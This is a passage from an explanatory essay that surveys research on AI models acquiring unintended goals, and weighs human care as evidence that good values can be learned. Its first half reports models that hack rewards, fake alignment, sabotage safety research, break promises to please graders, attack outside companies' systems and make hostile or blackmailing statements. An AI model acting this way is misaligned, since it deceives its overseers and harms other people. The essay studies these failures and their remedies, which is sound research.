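The first demonstrations used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end anyway.

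In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or dies in those conditions has a different problem, since it lacks the skill to reach any goal.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the imagined search for doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

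In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues liken such cases to the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness.

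Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

More varied training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. But developers have to know which feature to vary, which is much easier in a game with one coin than when training a large language model.

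CoinRun normally puts the coin at the far end of a level, but the experimenters moved it for the test. They never rewarded the agent for running right. The result held when they repeated the training with different random starting points. These are therefore well-supported examples of an unintended goal, but the rates apply only to these games.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a stranger case, which Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found by accident. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The examples didn't label the code as insecure or mention harming anyone.

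The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when Betley and colleagues asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes answered that AI should rule the world or that humans should be enslaved. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas.

The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide because Betley and colleagues chose the smaller set afterwards for its interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

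Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

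Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That seems right for their experiments, but they found the safe stopping points by testing for misalignment and comparing each model with its counterpart trained on secure code. A developer who did not suspect a problem would have no reason to run those tests or make that comparison.

It is also doubtful that the hostile answers express a goal. A model that gives one such answer in 17 and pleasant answers otherwise is not steadily pursuing world domination. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer a better description in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They propose that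 the model had already learned about such characters from human writing, and that the narrow training activated one.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar result when a model was rewarded for bad advice. A reward is only a number and can't describe a villain's personality, which suggests that the model already had one to draw on. The misalignment was easy to undo. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely.

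In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the bad code or advice but did not ask for the hostility towards humans that followed. The percentages are real, but they apply only to models trained on bad examples.

### Cheating that spreads

Deliberately training a model on insecure code is unusual, but developers sometimes reward cheating by mistake. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to worse kinds of behaviour.

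*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers first gave a model information about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. In unrelated tests, it also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, although the training had rewarded neither behavior.

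Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to repeat this with open models. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, a model could frame a colleague to gain influence. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time, and another, trained identically except for the random seed, did so 39% of the time. The first version averaged 12.8% across all six tests, mostly because of this one.

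Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Both Anthropic and Jose and Stastny largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misbehavior comes less from the cheating than from what the model learns about itself by doing something it has been told is wrong. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method in their own models.

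Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view and continued to do so under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor predictor of how later training will change it.

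In a larger experiment that was closer to ordinary development, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew contained exploitable flaws (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They think this plausibly approximates what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside companies' computers to steal the answers to a test. One simulation was based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack, so Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to the real incidents.

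The same model appeared well aligned in tests without an obvious grader (the process that scores a model's work). The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seemed to pursue a high score on its current task, even if that meant doing a great deal of harm. This is quite different from the villainous behavior that appeared after training on insecure code. The researchers chose the flawed environments, but they did not train the model to attack other companies. Their summary describes instances but doesn't give a rate.

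### Siding with the grader

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader is hard to distinguish from one that shares its developers' goals, because both behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

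The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. A model whose only goal is to do what the leadership wants should follow the leadership in both cases, whereas a *reward-seeker* should follow the grader.

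Many of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, which kept the model's views about right and wrong from affecting the measurement. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority, and the method usually identified that authority.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

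In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

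The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the late version, the odds of a broken promise were 87/13, or about 6.7, with one set of documents and 9/91, or about 0.1, with the other. Swapping the documents therefore changed the odds by a factor of about 68, compared with about 2 for the early version.

The late version had broken promises about as often before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The experimenters supplied false information about who wanted what, but the tendency to side with the grader came from OpenAI's training run, which nobody had designed to produce it. This makes the study better evidence about ordinary training than studies in which researchers supplied bad code or flawed tests.

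It also reports rates, based on about 300 trials per condition in the promise test. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of their four main sets of coding tasks. The saved versions of o3 were also not the model that OpenAI released. The method can't show whether approval is a model's final goal or a means to something else.

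Training on cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models that other researchers had made. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in the other from 2 to 15.

### Repairing known failures

Several of these problems are easy to remedy, and AI systems can now find remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

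They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that starts at 60% and reaches 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. If one test showed no improvement, the whole score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only the easiest test.

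For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' methods beat theirs on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could choose the best of about 150 attempts.

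Agents in the experiment also misbehaved in ways that nobody had tried to provoke. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents were doing real work, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught.

Chen and colleagues studied failures that already have good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves work that is hard to check. Agents might produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Reward-seeking is also hard to check, because a model that seeks high scores may do very well on tests of its alignment.

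### Metaphor and data

The book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies much more on evolution than on experiments like these. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, object that this leaves the book's main claim almost without evidence. They note that the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites effectively no empirical research.

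The book's online supplement lists some real cases, such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. They also complain that the theory can accommodate any result, because bad behaviour is taken to confirm it and an AI that behaves well may be pretending. They compare this distrust of good behaviour to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

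One reader of the essay replied that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are much more capable. The reader added that when researchers do demonstrate a problem, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial, even though it was only meant to show that the problem is plausible. Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's preferences were alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

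An artificial set-up is enough to show that training *can* produce unintended goals, so the appeal to plausibility defends that claim well. But it is a poor defence of the book's much stronger claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, because deliberately contrived cases can't establish how often preferences would match.

Even the rates from such tests need careful interpretation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that they searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, and adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 20 runs, its true rate for that scenario could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

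The o3 study seems to weaken the charge that the worry can't be tested. Højmark and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would make models more sensitive to their graders, and the measurements could have shown no change. But the study supports a narrower theory than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect preferences that are practically impossible to predict, whereas wanting a high score is a fairly predictable result of training with scores.

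It is also unclear whether such a goal is alien, since students also study to pass exams rather than to learn. The hostile characters that Wang and colleagues found fit Barnett's "human drives" even better. However, almost any behaviour can be called "human", and Barnett and colleagues say much the same about "alien".

They are more convincing when they point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. This is good evidence that current models seldom pursue such plans openly. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because the model that Qi and colleagues trained also seemed well behaved whenever there was no score to win.

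### From these models to stronger ones

These experiments don't depend on an analogy with biology, but using them to predict the behaviour of more capable AI still requires extrapolating from today's models. The evidence for that extrapolation is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), and Betley's group had seen the same pattern among OpenAI's models. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

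Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They expect this to continue, since AI systems will probably pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods of control will have to work the first time they are used on a system that could defeat everyone, and that success with weaker systems can't guarantee this.

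Gradual progress helps only if developers can see the problems at each stage, which may be harder with more capable models. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a choice between the user and the grader as a test. One model sided with the user because it expected the graders to reward that.

The repairs also need to work on larger models. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues worked on had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, while consistent emergent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion. In an early trial on a much larger model, an automated researcher used about 2,400 training examples to bring an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment scores. But the scores covered only the same ten failures, which people already knew how to measure.

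## Human care as proof that learned minds can acquire good values

Training can give a model goals that nobody intended, so people who hope for well-behaved AI need a reason to think it can also produce good ones. Many of them point to the care that people learn to feel for others.

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers had neglected this evidence. Their argument has four steps:

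1. Some people care about others for those others' own sake.
2. Everything real has a cause, so some process inside people produces this care.
3. Much of that process happens within a single lifetime, in brains that researchers can observe.
4. So a learning process that yields caring minds exists, and researchers can study it.

Turner compares humans to "protein computers" left behind by an alien visitor. In this thought experiment, the alien says its species solved the alignment problem long ago by training some of these machines. It has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for greater intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the machines behind. Any sensible researcher would start studying how they work.

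Turner objected to researchers' habit of starting from invented problems. For example, they had asked how to program an idealized agent with vast computing power to fill the universe with diamonds. Turner compared this to looking for a lost phone at a precise spot in rural Argentina because a friend thought it was promising. He would first ask why some people already value diamonds. One reader replied that nobody values diamonds for their chemical structure, and that clever marketing explains much of their appeal. But Turner's argument works just as well if the example is people who value dogs.

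A more serious complaint was that the argument doesn't include a method for producing good values. Another reader compared it to announcing that nuclear forces hold a lot of energy, which is true but of little use until somebody finds a way to release it. Turner's supporters answered that physicists had tried hard to release nuclear energy, while hardly anyone had tried to learn from how people acquire values. Both points seem fair. The existence of caring people refutes the claim that no learned mind can acquire good values, but it doesn't show how to produce such a mind.

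### From a smile to a friendship

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes mostly can't build in human care. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, so a person's concept of "my friend" forms in a place and pattern that genes can't fix in advance. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about friends, family or death. AI developers have the same difficulty if they want to reward a network for thinking about trees, because before training they don't know how it will represent a tree.

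Genes can predict where the nerve cells of the eye will be, however. They could wire a crude detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger a reward. Turner and Pope's *shard theory* explains how values might grow from such simple beginnings. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning. In outline:

1. Genes supply simple reward signals, for things such as sweetness, warmth or a smile, along with the brain's rules for learning.
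2. A child learns to predict the world and so forms concepts, including concepts of particular people.
3. When a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts that seem to have led to it. Researchers call this *credit assignment*.
4. The strengthened thoughts become a lasting influence on decisions in similar situations, which Turner and Pope call a *shard*.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the reward system, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person comes to value the friendship.

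A standard learning rule shows how this might build up. Let V be how good the brain expects an activity to be, r the reward it receives and α the learning rate. After each experience,

V ← V + α(r − V).

If V starts at 0, each meeting with the friend brings a reward of 1 and α is 0.2, then V rises to 0.2 after one meeting, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. V changes only for things the person has done. This rule is much simpler than shard theory, but it is enough to show why people's values depend on their history as well as on what their brains would find rewarding.

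One critic of the claim about genes argued that the older parts of the brain controlled the body long before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the old fear response, so genes reach some learned concepts indirectly. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Another reader suggested that genes could in effect store a few examples of a thing and then find whichever brain cells respond to them most. Turner thought such arrangements unlikely, and at one point gave a 3% chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought.

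ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and found that it resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns from rewards in a particular setting. The theory leaves out top-down influences, which can make learned values less tied to one setting. For example, someone can give up meat after reading an argument against factory farming, without having been repeatedly rewarded for caring about pigs.

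### Toddlers, foster rats and blind adults

Children help others by the age of 18 months. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello staged ten mishaps, such as an adult dropping a clothes peg while hanging up washing and failing to reach it. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, although nobody rewarded or praised them. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched things that were out of reach. In a later experiment, toddlers who had received a toy for helping were then less willing to help than those who had received nothing. This is evidence against the idea that children help only for what adults give them, though it doesn't rule out that their brains reward them for helping.

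Evidence from younger infants is weaker. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a puppet-like character trying to climb a hill, and nearly all the babies then reached for a character that had helped it rather than one that had pushed it down. But when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. An 18-month-old has already had a year and a half to learn, so we can't tell from the toddlers' behavior how much of their helpfulness was inborn.

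An experiment with rats separates the two influences better. Rats will open a small door to free a trapped companion. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats also free strangers of a familiar strain, but generally not rats of a strain they have never met. White rats raised from birth among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but ignored strangers of their own strain. The urge to help may be inborn, but these rats learned whom to help from the rats they grew up with, which is close to what shard theory predicts.

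Turner also cites people who are blind from birth. They never see a smile or a cute face, so any reward circuits that depend on sight never operate, yet as far as Turner can tell they care about others as much as anyone does. This suggests that human care doesn't depend on one particular trigger. It doesn't show that care can develop without any inborn social triggers, because blind infants still hear voices and feel people holding them.

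The layout of the social brain seems more predictable than Turner assumed, at least at the scale of whole regions. Turner also argues from blindness that a genetic circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in people born blind, because areas of their brains take on different functions. But Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2009 that blind and sighted adults use the same regions when they think about other people's beliefs. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues had people born blind feel 3D-printed faces, and part of the area that sighted people use to recognize faces responded. A single concept such as "my friend" could still lie anywhere within these regions.

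### The button

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope imagines a button that would give whoever presses it the greatest possible pleasure but kill someone they love. Most people would refuse to press it, which shows that they don't aim at the pleasure that trained them. Their refusal also shows that learned values can be stable, since they would act on their love for a brother or a daughter in a situation unlike any they grew up with.

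The mismatch between people's values and reward is good news for anyone who wants minds to care about things in the world, because a person perfectly aligned with reward would press a button that delivered it directly.

The learning rule explains the refusal. Someone who has never pressed the button has no learned attraction to it, and judges the plan by what they already value. A participant in the discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes the same point about heroin. He avoids the drug even though it would produce a very high reward in his brain's reward circuitry, so anyone who examined only that circuitry would get his values wrong.

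The rule also explains why the refusal might not last after a first press. If the button gives a reward of 10, one press raises its value from 0 to 2, more than twice the value of the friendship after ten meetings. Doctors reported a similar case in 1986. A woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain discovered that it also gave her erotic pleasure, and she spent whole days stimulating herself and neglected her family. She had not chosen the electrode for pleasure, and her earlier values hadn't prepared her for the experience.

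A mismatch between what a reward measures and what an AI learns can be good or bad. Crude reward signals in the human brain lead to love of particular people, so developers may not need a signal that captures everything they care about. But the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows the same kind of mismatch, and what it learned was not useful.

A learner's values also depend on what it connects with the reward. In *Self-dialogue*, an imaginary debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist describes a machine that dispenses a delicious cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. Nobody would come to love wispy clouds this way; they would want the cookies and would happily break into the machine to get them. An AI rewarded for helping people might likewise want the reward without caring about the people.

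*Reward button alignment* considers deliberately training an AI to want a button pressed for its own sake. Developers would let the AI watch them press the button just before each reward, until it would work to earn presses. So the theory that explains how people come to love their friends also explains how an AI could develop this desire.

### Marking our own work

People judge human values by human standards, so it is no surprise that they score well. One critic compared this to a magician who asks someone to pick a card, looks at it and announces that it was the right one. We know what human learning was supposedly aiming for only from how people behave, and then we admire how closely their behaviour matches. The critic showed that a defender could count almost any trait as a success:

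| Trait | Example | How a defender could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Empathy | Success |
| Rare and bad | Psychopathy | Success, with a few exceptions |
| Rare and good | Boundless compassion | Not a failure, because it was never a normal human value |
| Common and bad | Selfishness, rudeness | Not a failure, because it is a normal part of being human |

Only a trait that was both common and terrible would count as a failure, and a society full of people with such a trait would probably not last. The critic added that people also behave well out of self-interest, since most need other people's goodwill. Voudouris and colleagues similarly credit social norms and institutions with making it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people. AI systems operate without most of those constraints.

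The critic's opponent replied that brain research and machine learning provide evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. This reply would be good if researchers could read the reward system's targets directly from the brain, but they can't yet do so in any detail.

A simpler reply is that the existence proof doesn't depend on human learning having a target. An observer with no moral opinions could record that people feed helpless infants, nurse the sick and occasionally give a kidney to a stranger. Developers would like AI systems to treat people in similar ways, and it doesn't matter whether anything was aiming for this behavior when humans acquired it. The objection does defeat the stronger argument that human learning reliably hits its target and that AI training will therefore do so too. It also shows why the most informative cases are those in which people have power and face no consequences.

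### Drives that a machine may lack

In *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality* (2014), Narvaez recounts that Darwin traced the moral sense to the parental and social instincts of mammals, and adds that the way people raise children also shapes it. If the moral sense requires both the instincts and the upbringing, an AI that learned as humans do but lacked those instincts might learn all about people without caring what happens to them.

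Some people do seem to lack part of the inborn basis for caring about others. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous seven-year-olds and other children to genes. *The heritability of human values* (2022) uses research of this kind to criticize shard theory. Turner answers that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability runs in families too, but there was no selection pressure for an algebra circuit, so the genes probably act on how well the brain learns. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions. Learning would then account for most of an adult's desires, but the few thousand inborn lines could still be decisive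 if nobody knows what they are.

Byrnes makes the strongest case for inborn drives in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He finds shard theory's account of human decency unsatisfying and attributes that decency mostly to what he calls *Approval Reward*. We feel good when someone we like is pleased with us, and the brain extends this to imagined approval, so we also take pride in doing the right thing when nobody is watching. For example, a teenager who plans to become a doctor in 15 years can't be learning from the reward of having become one, but can enjoy being the sort of person who studies for it. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward may produce reward signals thousands of times a day.

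Ordinary reinforcement learning has no equivalent of Approval Reward. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot visibly followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following them, which would give it a reason to cheat when it was alone. The human reward system can respond to a person's thoughts as well as their visible behaviour. He thinks an AI trained mainly by reinforcement would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately added it, and that they don't yet know how.

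Others base the objection on evolutionary history, arguing that empathy helped our ancestors survive and that AI will never go through the same selection. Turner replies that the same argument would prove that planes can't fly, since nobody bred them for flight. Selection explains why care exists but not how it works, and engineers only need to know how it works. This is a good reply to the historical argument, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, who is asking what in the brain produces care today.

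Pope is more hopeful because people differ so much in how caring they are. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection finds a much kinder person, whatever generates kindness can probably go further. He also points out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight work for aircraft that carry a hundred tons. However, someone trying to choose the kindest person might instead choose the one who is best at appearing kind.

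### Looking for the circuits

Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to work out how the social instincts operate. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a part that genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies the rewards, but it can't read the concepts in the first. How, then, can hearing that somebody finds you attractive set off an inborn reaction? Byrnes proposes four ingredients:

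- **Crude detectors.** Inborn circuits respond to human faces, voices and movements, and raise a signal that means roughly "another person".
- **Learned predictors.** Other circuits learn which thoughts come just before that signal, so that merely thinking of someone can set it off. In the same way, people flinch when they hear that there is a spider behind them.
- **Forced attention.** A detector also drags attention to whatever triggered it. Someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appeared therefore learns to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift.
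- **Borrowed feelings.** The "another person" signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's, and the older part of the brain can respond to it.

Byrnes combines these ingredients into a proposed circuit that makes people enjoy the happiness of those they like. He also uses it to explain the wish for approval, because someone who has just made eye contact with you is often thinking about you. He is very confident about the first two ingredients, fairly confident about the others and much less sure of the circuit itself. In a May 2026 revision, he still calls the theory a sketch.

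The same circuit produces spite, which makes people enjoy the suffering of those they hate, and *Social drives 1* (2025) adds a drive to pick fights with enemies. Anyone copying human instincts into a machine would want to leave these out, but that may be difficult if one mechanism produces both compassion and spite. A separate 2022 proposal, to identify the brain's prosocial algorithms and build them into AI, faced a similar worry that a mind which truly loves its neighbour may also hate whoever kills that neighbour.

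Language models may get some of this without anyone copying the brain, because they learn from people's writing. Byrnes agrees that the models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. He takes no side on whether this will last as they become more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. That position is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because such models now do work that takes skilled people a day or more. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer was impressed by how friendly a capable coding agent had remained, but Byrnes still expected a later kind of AI to be ruthless.

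Some researchers have tried to apply findings about human care to these models. In 2018 Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues scanned people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and found that brain responses to one's own pain and to a stranger's pain were more alike in the donors than in other people. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio borrowed the idea and trained language models to have similar internal activity when processing a sentence about themselves and a matching sentence about someone else.

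They then tested the models with a story in which a burglar asks which of two rooms holds the more valuable object, and the model has a reason to send him to the wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model lied 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% after it. The rate for a 78-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 2.7%. These are large effects on honesty, but how they relate to care is less clear, because an honest answer helped the burglar find the more valuable object.

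## How far human care holds under power and in new conditions

A model that learns to tell the truth in one situation, even to a burglar, may still lie in others, and people who are kind in ordinary life can become less kind when their circumstances change. Developers who hope to build a caring AI need its care to survive temptation, unfamiliar situations and, if the AI is very capable, great power over people. Humans provide some evidence about how well care holds up under each of these conditions.

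### The reluctance to kill

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used violence as a test case. People who attacked others at random often died or became outcasts, so they left fewer descendants. But violence was sometimes an advantage, and by high estimates the average human ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Even so, most people today find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it.

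Garfinkel sees three weaknesses in this reluctance. People overcome it when the incentives are strong enough, and a small minority hardly feel it. It also weakens when the method is unlike anything our ancestors had, so ordering a drone strike is easier than killing someone with a rock.

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s suggest how much distance matters. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were stronger and stronger electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest level. When they had to press his hand onto the shock plate, 12 of 40 did. (The man was acting, and some volunteers later said they had suspected it.)

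How often people kill also depends on their surroundings. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 0.4% of people would die by homicide over 70 years, so the average person would kill about 0.004 people, roughly one-sixtieth of the ancestral estimate of 0.25. The comparison is rough because the modern figure leaves out war deaths and the ancestral estimate is high. But human genes have not changed enough to explain such a drop, so laws, police and prosperity probably account for much of it. An AI that no police force could restrain would lack some of those supports.

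Garfinkel calls the human case moderately reassuring for anyone who wants to train AI systems not to murder, and gives it a B-minus. The case would be more worrying if people avoided killing only to escape punishment, and more reassuring if they never killed for abstract causes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks even this is too generous, because AI systems will not face the situations our ancestors faced or have similar senses and bodies. Shah would rather experiment on language models, because researchers know far more about how they are trained than about the distant human past.

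That is good advice for forecasters, but the case is still an existence proof that a process which sometimes rewarded killing can produce minds that mostly refuse to kill.

### People who feel little concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5% had it. The estimate depended heavily on the test. It was 1.2% in studies that used versions of the standard checklist, which a clinician fills in, and 5.4% in studies that used other methods, mostly questionnaires.

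The rate was 1.9% in samples from the general community but 12.9% among managers and other staff of certain organisations. The difference fits the common suspicion that ruthless people tend to reach powerful positions. But the higher figure comes from only three studies with 668 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 25%.

Even a rare trait matters if one person without concern for others can do great harm. In a group of 20 people, the chance that at least one has psychopathy is

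1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21%

at the checklist rate, and about 94% at the rate for organisations. AI systems may vary less than people do. A million copies of one model have largely the same values, so if the original cares about people, the copies probably will too, and if it doesn't, none of them will.

A single model may not have one fixed character, however. A participant in a debate about AI and kindness pointed out that humans range from the Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to imitate people could behave like any of them in the right conditions. Researchers found a toxic character inside GPT-4o, which gives this worry empirical support.

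### Experiments on power

Power itself may reduce concern for others. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) asked 146 students to write about a time when they had controlled other people or a time when other people had controlled them. Students who recalled having power rated their sensitivity to others' feelings at 4.14 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33 for those who recalled being controlled. The difference was 1.45 standard deviations, which is very large for a short writing exercise. In a timed sorting test, the students who recalled having power also associated violence less strongly with bad things, although both groups still made the association.

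The result is hard to take at face value because the exercise changed the students' empathy more than twice as much as it changed how powerful they felt, which shifted by only 0.55 standard deviations. The study also had no neutral group, so remembering dependence may have raised concern while remembering power had no effect.

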